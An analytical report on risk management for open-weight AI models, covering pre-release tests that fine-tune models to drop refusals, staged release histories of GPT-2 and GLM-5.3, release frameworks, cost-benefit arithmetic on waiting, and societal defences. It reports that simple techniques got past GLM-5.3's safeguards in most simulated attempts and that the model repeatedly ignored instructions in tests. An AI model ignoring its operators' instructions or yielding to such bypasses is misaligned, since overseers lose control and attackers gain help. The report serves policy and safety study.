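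OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text in several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the success of O'Brien and colleagues, and suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on the details. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, and a model trained on the remaining half may still learn most of the subject.

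Few developers have reported fine-tuning their open-weight models for harm before release to test their safeguards. An August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had done so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities when it assessed its Llama models. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does assess its open models before release, but outsiders cannot read those assessments to judge them.

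*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a second test. Before publishing the models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, the company fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests and tested these on tasks involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also commissioned four outside organisations to examine Inkling. The company stated that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard".

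| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the extra training | To stop refusals and to improve ability in biology and hacking | To stop refusals |
| Imagined attacker | Skilled, with at least $1 million for computing | Not described |
| Models compared | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking, o3 | Unnamed open-weight models |
| Result | Biology: at or slightly above other open models, mostly below o3; hacking: below o3 | No new help with dangerous tasks; similar to other open models |
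| Detailed scores | In the paper | None given |

As described, the Inkling test measured only what the model could do once it stopped refusing, whereas Wallace and colleagues also tried to teach gpt-oss new skills. Without scores or named comparison models, outsiders cannot check how close the result was or repeat the comparison a year later. Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

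### How a good result goes out of date

A worst-case test shows what testers could get out of a model with the tools and training methods they had. Those methods keep improving after release, and anyone can apply the newer ones to the published weights. The same paper on open problems describes the hidden abilities that such tests miss, or "capability overhangs", as poorly understood in open-weight models. Researchers rarely go back to a published model to measure what newer methods add.

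The repeat tests of TAR are an exception. An early published version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the standard biosecurity test, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the questions in a normal chat format and had people or another AI model read the full answers. The score rose above 45 per cent without any change to the weights. A developer relying on the first result would have released a model with more dangerous knowledge than the test had shown.

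Many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking had little to do with hacking skill, which suggests where later gains might come from. It misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues ran the model with simple software, and they cite earlier work in which performance improved when a more elaborate system kept track of progress and divided up tasks. Cheaper computing would also help, since they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but not someone searching a copy of a program for flaws in private.

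Some new methods don't make a model more capable. Having several copies of gpt-oss vote on the answer didn't improve its biology scores, and training it on successful solutions from a stronger model didn't improve its hacking. Wallace and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for general problem-solving. A model that its developer has trained close to its limits may have less room to improve after release than one released with less training.

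The comparison with other models also goes out of date. Vonk gives Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 on two hacking tests. It built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. On a harder test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while the previous version, GLM-5.2, scored zero. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in the debate over open weights. But if the figures are right, a developer that now compares its model with the best open one is comparing it with a far more dangerous model than OpenAI did in August 2025.

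Wallace and colleagues foresaw that a series of releases could each add only a little risk to what already existed and together reach a dangerous level, so they advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

The same progress can make an outdated test of an older model less important. Someone who wants help with hacking in late 2026 has little reason to improve gpt-oss when GLM-5.3 is free to download. An older model is more of a concern if it has knowledge that newer ones lack. For instance, if developers start filtering dangerous biology out of their training data, the most capable open model in that area might be one published before they began.

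## Staged release as a way to learn before publishing weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can let people use the model on its own servers and see what goes wrong. Staged release means widening access in steps and deciding after each step whether to go further. It makes sense because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

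A developer that waits too long to publish weights loses some months of benefit, but the effects of publishing too soon may last as long as anyone keeps a copy of the file.

### The stages of access

The stages differ in who uses the model and what they can do to it.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that specialists know how to look for | Almost everything, unless testers receive the weights themselves |
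| Monitored public access | Rare faults, common jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | Access to the model, but not answers that users have already saved |
| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers' training weakens safeguards or adds abilities | Access to the model and to every derivative on the provider's servers |
| Published weights | The effects of any modification that anyone tries and reports | Only what is on the developer's own servers |

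A small group of vetted testers is likely to miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will probably not show up in a thousand trials, but it should appear about ten times in ten million public conversations, though someone still has to notice it. People planning serious misuse have good reason to stay away while the developer is watching, especially if it has announced that the weights will be out in two weeks.

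Some safety research requires access to a model's internal workings. Thinking Machines would give vetted researchers this access. It argues that outsiders learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights. But a developer that sends researchers the weights has already given up some control over them. Meta's first LLaMA weights went only to approved applicants and leaked within about a week. Letting researchers work on the developer's own machines avoids most of that risk.

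Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, admits that letting customers train a model allows worse misuse than ordinary access does. Hosted fine-tuning also shows the developer some of what will happen once the weights are public, while the developer can still switch off a harmful derivative. But customers generally can't merge the model with another, edit its weights directly or interfere with its internal activity while it runs, all of which anyone with a downloaded copy can try.

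### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, few by today's standards, but it wrote unusually fluent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company at first published only a version with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

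Each of these steps released another set of weights that could not be recalled. OpenAI was using smaller models to learn about a larger one, which works only if the smaller models behave like the larger one.

The nearly nine months of waiting produced some evidence, which OpenAI summarised in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version, so the last increase in size seemed to add little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune the model to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

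OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it could not monitor how people used the smaller versions they had downloaded. The wait gave other people time to study the model and produced a detector, but OpenAI eventually published everything it had held back. In August, before the full release, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own reproduction of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing.

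### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, partly on hacking exercises. The company wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2.

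Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, citing Reuters, reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

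The weights came out on 25 August, after an eleven-day wait and three days before the deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by the Italian technology company noze.

Z.ai's model card contains no findings from the partners' review. The scores it lists for ExploitBench and CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, are the same as those announced on 14 August. So there is no sign that the review led Z.ai to reduce the model's hacking ability, though the company may have strengthened the refusals without mentioning it. The licence, which Z.ai had not announced at launch, includes one precaution. Companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that sell access to models must pass a Z.ai security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. That could give Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts, but not over criminals who download the model.

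The most informative results came from outsiders after the weights were public. On 17 September the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Twelve days later Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. In October the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

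Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but if simple techniques do defeat the published model's safeguards, someone could probably have discovered this in August through a hosted version, when Z.ai could still train the model further. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads.

Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still holding back the main one. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash had already been available anonymously on several platforms under the name Ox Alpha. It had therefore in effect gone through a stage of hosted public use. By 2 September, Flash, which the delay did not cover, had been downloaded 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the more capable GLM-5.3.

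### The stages proposed by Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines set out its stages on 31 July 2026, after its own first release. On 16 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the weights of Inkling were out and that those of Inkling-Small would follow once testing was complete, which they did within about two weeks. The company used the time before release for internal and outside safety tests, and it mentions no change to either model as a result.

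For future models, it proposes starting with a limited group, then widening to monitored public access and possibly publishing the weights, with hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate step. At each stage the developer should pick "the most open option the evidence supports". A model might stay at one stage until society's defences improve, and giving defenders early access is meant to help improve them.

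The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, or what should stop a release. It promises a fuller framework that will include stop conditions. These matter because a developer that has spent heavily on a model and sees rivals catching up can find reasons to treat almost any result as permission to continue. Committing to the conditions before seeing the results would make that harder.

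### A decision rule from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a rule for deciding how to release a powerful open-weight model. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A model is green if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or trained it for harm. Its developer may publish the weights. A yellow model's risks are tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra precautions. The developer should release it in stages, limit it to approved users, or host it while deciding whether to publish the weights. If a model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons, the developer suspends or postpones the release and re-evaluates the model.

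Developers judge where the threshold lies by considering where people will run the model, who might use it to cause harm, what a well-resourced group could make it do, and how much harm society can withstand. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and offer no formula. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer can't restrict access later.

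Under this approach, the same model can be acceptable in a well-defended country and unacceptable in a poorly defended one. But published weights reach both, so a developer that plans to publish them should presumably judge the model by the countries least able to cope with it.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues advise shifting to "ecosystem-level responses". Elsewhere in the framework, they suggest that platforms and hosts check who their users are and monitor use, that developers look for publicly hosted derivatives, and that the industry share warnings. These measures could reduce use of the model but would not restore the developer's control over it. A mistaken green rating is therefore much more serious than a mistaken red one, which the developer can correct by publishing later.

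Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, stating that Z.ai published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations. But they cite Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, which came before the weights were released and can only show what the company planned. They also don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in, or whether a yellow model has to become green before its weights are released. Z.ai employees helped write the framework, so this is not an outside assessment of the release.

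### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a landowner can build on a wild valley now or wait. Building destroys the valley for good, but an owner who waits can still build later. If the owner expects to learn more about what the valley is worth in the meantime, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Building now makes sense only if its other advantages over waiting are worth at least that much.

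The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose that publishing a model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and hosting it yields 7. With probability p, the model has a flaw that will cause a harm of 60 in the second period if the weights are public. If the developer hosts the model first, it discovers an existing flaw with probability d and withdraws the model, which yields 0 in the second period. If it finds nothing, it publishes the model.

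Publishing at once is worth, on average,

10 + 10 − 60p = 20 − 60p.

Hosting first is worth

7 + 10(1 − pd) − 60p(1 − d) = 17 − 60p + 50pd.

Here pd is the chance that there is a flaw and hosting reveals it, while p(1 − d) is the chance that there is a flaw and hosting misses it. Hosting first is better when 50pd is greater than 3, or

pd > 3/50 = 6 per cent.

Waiting reduces value by 3 in the first period, and each discovery avoids a loss of 60 but gives up a benefit of 10. If p is 10 per cent and d is 80 per cent, pd is 8 per cent, so hosting first is worth 15 and publishing at once is worth 14. If d is 20 per cent, hosting first is worth 12, so publishing at once is better for the developer.

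The calculation assumes that the developer always acts on what it finds. If it would withdraw the model only half the time, waiting is worthwhile only when pd exceeds 12 per cent. None of the three developers is known to have permanently withheld weights because of something it learned while waiting. Perhaps they found nothing serious enough, but their records don't show that they would have withheld the weights if they had.

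A longer wait is more likely to reveal a flaw before the weights are published. If each week of hosting had a one-in-ten chance of revealing an existing flaw, the chance of finding it within two weeks would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take 16 weeks. A short wait has smaller drawbacks, so it can be worthwhile even if developers find little.

Staging is worth least against flaws that appear only after someone modifies the weights. Ordinary hosted use can't reveal these, so d is close to zero and waiting simply costs 3, however likely the flaw is. If p is above 10 per cent, the developer shouldn't publish after the wait either, because hosting the model in both periods yields 14 and publishing at once yields less than that. (This assumes that the flaw does no damage while the model is hosted.)

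Most models could have both kinds of flaw. In the example with p at 10 per cent and d at 80 per cent, suppose that a share m of possible flaws appears only after modification. The chance of discovering a flaw by hosting then falls to 8(1 − m) per cent, which is below the required 6 per cent if m is more than a quarter. Hosted fine-tuning can reveal some of the flaws that appear only after modification, and worst-case tests can reveal more. Without either, a long period of trouble-free hosting provides very little evidence about what people will be able to do by modifying the weights.

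### The case against waiting

Hosting a model provides only some of the benefits of publishing it. Tse and colleagues mention organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises, places without reliable internet, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect. If hosting yielded 4 per period in the example instead of 7, waiting would be worthwhile only when pd exceeded 12 per cent. Cost matters too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, expected GLM-5.3 to be a boon for defensive security because it was cheap. But most users can't have lost much by waiting eleven days for GLM-5.3.

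Delaying the release of weights also leaves the developer to choose who examines the model. A Chinese lab may not think to invite a US government agency or a direct competitor, but both published important results on GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Letting outsiders examine a model without an invitation is a real advantage of openness, but those results came too late to improve the copies people had already downloaded. Independent testers with early access could have provided some of the same scrutiny while the developer could still fix the model.

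A developer also cannot wait for proof of safety. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). At some point a developer has to decide despite remaining doubts, and if it keeps extending the wait, it has in practice chosen to keep the model closed.

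The hardest objection to answer is that rivals will publish anyway. Zhang notes that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages any one developer from holding back. Suppose the flaw in the example is a dangerous ability, and a rival has an even chance of publishing a model with the same ability and causing the same damage. Each discovery then avoids an expected loss of 30 instead of 60, but still forgoes the benefit of 10. The threshold for waiting rises to 3/20, or 15 per cent.

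The strength of this objection depends on what rivals have published. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, matched GLM-5.3 on a general index of ability, but in Z.ai's own tests it scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3. In July the US and UK AI safety institutes had found that Kimi K3 never achieved the test's most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 targets. The best closed models, without their safeguards, achieved it on 20 on average. Z.ai therefore could not point to an equally capable open rival in the area that had worried it. The objection is more convincing for models that lag behind those already available, but releasing them adds less risk anyway. It does not apply to flaws peculiar to one model, such as a hidden backdoor, because a rival's release would not spread them.

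## Protecting society when the model cannot be changed

Protecting the systems a dangerous model could attack can limit the harm it does. For example, if a model can break into a web server through a particular flaw, the server's owner can repair the flaw. That attack then fails no matter who runs the model or how they have modified it, because the repair doesn't require changing the weights.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach societal adaptation. It means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking the capability's existence and current spread as given. The paper contrasts this with measures that change the model or limit who can use it, such as refusal training, classifiers and staged release. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

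They recommend it partly because of open weights, but also because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Even if every leading developer kept its weights private, others would eventually build models with the same abilities, and some would leave out the safeguards.

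Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write fake emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords. A company can make its staff's names and addresses harder to find, so that the attack is harder to start (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise such emails and let only a few people open sensitive files, so that the attack is more likely to fail (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief gains less (remedy).

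Repairing vulnerable software is one defence against misuse of a model that cannot be changed. Like a repair to a model, it works only where somebody installs it, but the people who must install it have more reason to. The owner of a vulnerable server could be attacked, whereas somebody who misuses a model would lose a useful tool by updating it.

Screening DNA orders is a form of avoidance. Biologists commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer sends. The company can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Even perfect instructions from a model for making a virus are much less useful to someone who can't get the DNA. If the checks are voluntary, a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do them. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks among the things that make a society more resilient.

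These measures move the work from one developer to many other people. A hospital that has to replace its old computers because of a model it never used will pay for the replacements itself.

### Punishing harmful uses

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a realistic nude or sexual image. The ban, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act, covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

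The regulation sets different rules for those who supply a system and those who use it. A provider breaks the law if it supplies a system intended for making the banned material. It also breaks the law if its system can predictably be made to produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification" and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse. A business or other organisation that uses a system breaks the law only if it does so to make the material.

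The regulation therefore makes correction a legal duty, but it doesn't require developers of open-weight models to do the impossible. Under its preamble, corrective measures have to be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, such as through an open-source release. A developer that published an image model with sensible safeguards probably wouldn't be liable for what somebody made after retraining it. Liability may depend heavily on what counts as a significant modification, given that the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from a language model in less than ten minutes. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

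Campaigners had disagreed about how far the ban should go. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written in April, warned that a ban could go too far for open-source AI, and argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text of the law largely follows that view. In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, asked for the ban also to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were hosted on the sites. They argue that takedowns are inadequate because they come after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images.

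The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had achieved little on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites. These sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The testers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated image to avoid using a real person's picture. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude without asking for payment. The test can't prove that the sites would have broken the law with a real photo, but their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. The tenth site, which NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) describes as governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline.

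One day is too short to judge a law, and regulators have more options for acting against these websites than for recalling a model. A website that wants millions of visitors has to be easy to find and needs other companies' services. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. The Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps off their services.

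At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a regulator closes those sites, somebody else can build another on the same weights. Many such tools are already available on more general platforms. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of particular people, most of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular Spaces, which are web applications hosted by Hugging Face, and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The Next Web notes that bans do not usually target apps of this kind, and that only 3 per cent of the audited Spaces moderated their output.

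The AI Act places legal duties on "deployers", a term that excludes people who run a model at home for private purposes. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law, which the Act leaves in place, and they usually find out about the images only after the maker has shared them. The ban may therefore do most to reduce casual abuse by people who would use a website but wouldn't set up a model themselves.

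### How long defenders have

Defenders often get some warning, because a new ability usually appears in closed models before open-weight ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures this delay for hacking. It matches an open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates.

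AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind simulated an attack on a whole network. In one such test, "The Last Ones", the attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

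| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking.

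AISI is less confident in the network results because it had fewer network tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI just asked again.

The gap between open and closed models varies. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At first they didn't. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading closed models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3, published in late August, then came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Chrome tests,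 between four and five months after AISI had seen Mythos Preview's jump. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. During this time, someone with access to the best closed model has to find the flaws, software makers have to write repairs, and everyone else has to install them. AISI did not measure how long this takes, but many users have been slow to install repairs in the past. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had issued a repair for two months earlier.

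An example with invented figures shows how much a few months can matter. Suppose defenders need 90 days to find a set of flaws and write the repairs, and then half of the remaining vulnerable machines are repaired every 60 days. If the open model arrives after seven months (210 days), owners have had 120 days to install the repairs, and 25 per cent of the machines are still vulnerable. If it arrives after four months, owners have had only 30 days, and 71 per cent are still vulnerable. Shortening the gap by less than half nearly triples the number of vulnerable machines because all the lost time comes from the installation stage.

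The preparation time also mainly helps organisations with access to the best closed models. A small company benefits from the repairs that Anthropic's selected partners make with Mythos 5, but nobody may have examined the software it wrote for itself. The company might not be able to search that software with a comparable model until attackers can too.

### The case for openness

Much of the American technology industry has made that argument for publishing strong models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urges the US government not to restrict open weights prematurely. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter, it published its own position, warning of cyberattacks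 and biological attacks but stating that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

The letter's signatories admit that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and practise against attacks. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and repair them. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure can affect everyone. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which runs most of the internet and whose code anyone can inspect.

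A security team running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working through the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, because nobody can take away a model whose weights its users already hold. That same permanence makes a bad release hard to correct. Defenders with secret code may also be unable to send it to an outside company, but they can run an open-weight model locally.

Cost also matters, because a defender has to check everything while an attacker needs only one way in. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, a school or a volunteer software project could afford to check far more of its code. Criminals would pay less too, but well-funded ones could already pay for more attempts.

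The comparison with open-source software works less well for flaws in the model itself. Many teams may find and repair a flaw that lets a model help with break-ins, but the person who has to install the repair may be using the model to commit them.

### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a more careful argument. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, though others were at universities. They agree that releasing weights is irreversible, but say that critics should show the marginal risk of doing so, and set out six steps for assessing it:

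1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Applying these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse showed that six had left the analysis incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia. The six studies had not shown how much danger the models added, but this doesn't prove that the models were safe.

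Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that searches automatically for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model fine-tuned on one person's face lets a beginner make them easily, and it can run on a laptop or a phone.

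The first assessment has aged badly, though its method has not. It rested on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Defenders with access to the leading closed models still have better tools, for some months at a time. The other two assumptions are much less certain now that a free model can build complete attacks on Chrome.

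The result also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.2 added no new hacking ability over the best closed model of June 2026, but a criminal using the closed model would have had to get past its classifiers and risk a ban. GLM-5.2 added a good deal over what the same criminal could have run unobserved the day before its release. Both comparisons are legitimate, and people who choose different ones can disagree about a release while accepting the same test scores.

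The argument that openness helps defenders is strongest where attackers and defenders need the same tool and repairs are quick. Hacking comes closest to meeting these conditions, with exceptions such as medical devices and factory equipment that their owners can seldom update. Biology meets them less well. An open model might help a laboratory design a vaccine sooner, but the vaccine must still be tested on people, manufactured and distributed, and giving more teams the weights doesn't speed up any of those steps much. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 that found language models gave would-be attackers little more help than the internet did. Models have improved a great deal since then, and AISI reports that they now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is harder to learn from a web page than facts about a virus. DNA screening doesn't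 depend on keeping such knowledge secret, so it becomes more valuable as models improve.

The argument hardly works for sexual images. A woman whose photo somebody has turned into a fake nude gains no protection from having a copy of the same model. Better detection may help platforms remove the image faster, but other people may already have seen or saved it. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody could stop the spread of the general models, and recommended acting against variants made to produce such images and against the sharing of the images.

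### When a few copies are enough

Whether leftover copies of a flawed model matter depends on how the harm adds up. If the model gets dates wrong, or makes it easy for teenagers to create fake nude images of their classmates, total harm rises roughly with total use. Persuading 90 per cent of those users to stop or switch to a repaired version prevents about 90 per cent of the harm, though the rest may still be serious.

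A disaster that a single person could cause works differently. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy of a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1 per cent.

If a random 90 per cent of them switch to a repaired version, 1,000 dangerous copies remain and the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

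But the risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly. Suppose instead that 9,990 of these people would never cause a disaster and that each of the other ten has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one each year. The total annual risk is again about 1 per cent. If the 9,990 install the repair and the ten refuse it, only 0.1 per cent of people still have the uncorrected model, but the risk is unchanged.

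| What happens | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody installs the repair | About 1% |
| A random 90% install it | About 0.1% |
| Everyone except the ten dangerous people installs it | About 1% |
| Nobody installs it, but an outside defence stops nine attempts in ten | About 0.1% |

The last row is why DNA screening and similar measures are worth the effort. They work even on people who refuse every update, because they don't need those people's cooperation. The figure is optimistic if attackers can learn which suppliers don't screen, since ten determined people would all go to one of those. Screening by 90 per cent of suppliers may therefore stop far fewer than 90 per cent of attempts, and covering the last few suppliers can stop more attempts than covering the first hundred.

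The risk also accumulates over time. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 9.6 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it is 1 per cent. Legal penalties probably help least against such disasters. A fine of 7 per cent of turnover can deter a company that sells nudification tools, but someone planning mass murder has already accepted the risk of worse punishment.

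All these figures are invented, and nobody knows how many dangerous people hold a copy of any model. The number may be zero for most models, in which case leftover copies add nothing to this kind of risk. A developer can't find out by counting how many people have updated, because an update that 99 per cent of users adopt could remove nearly all the danger or none of it.

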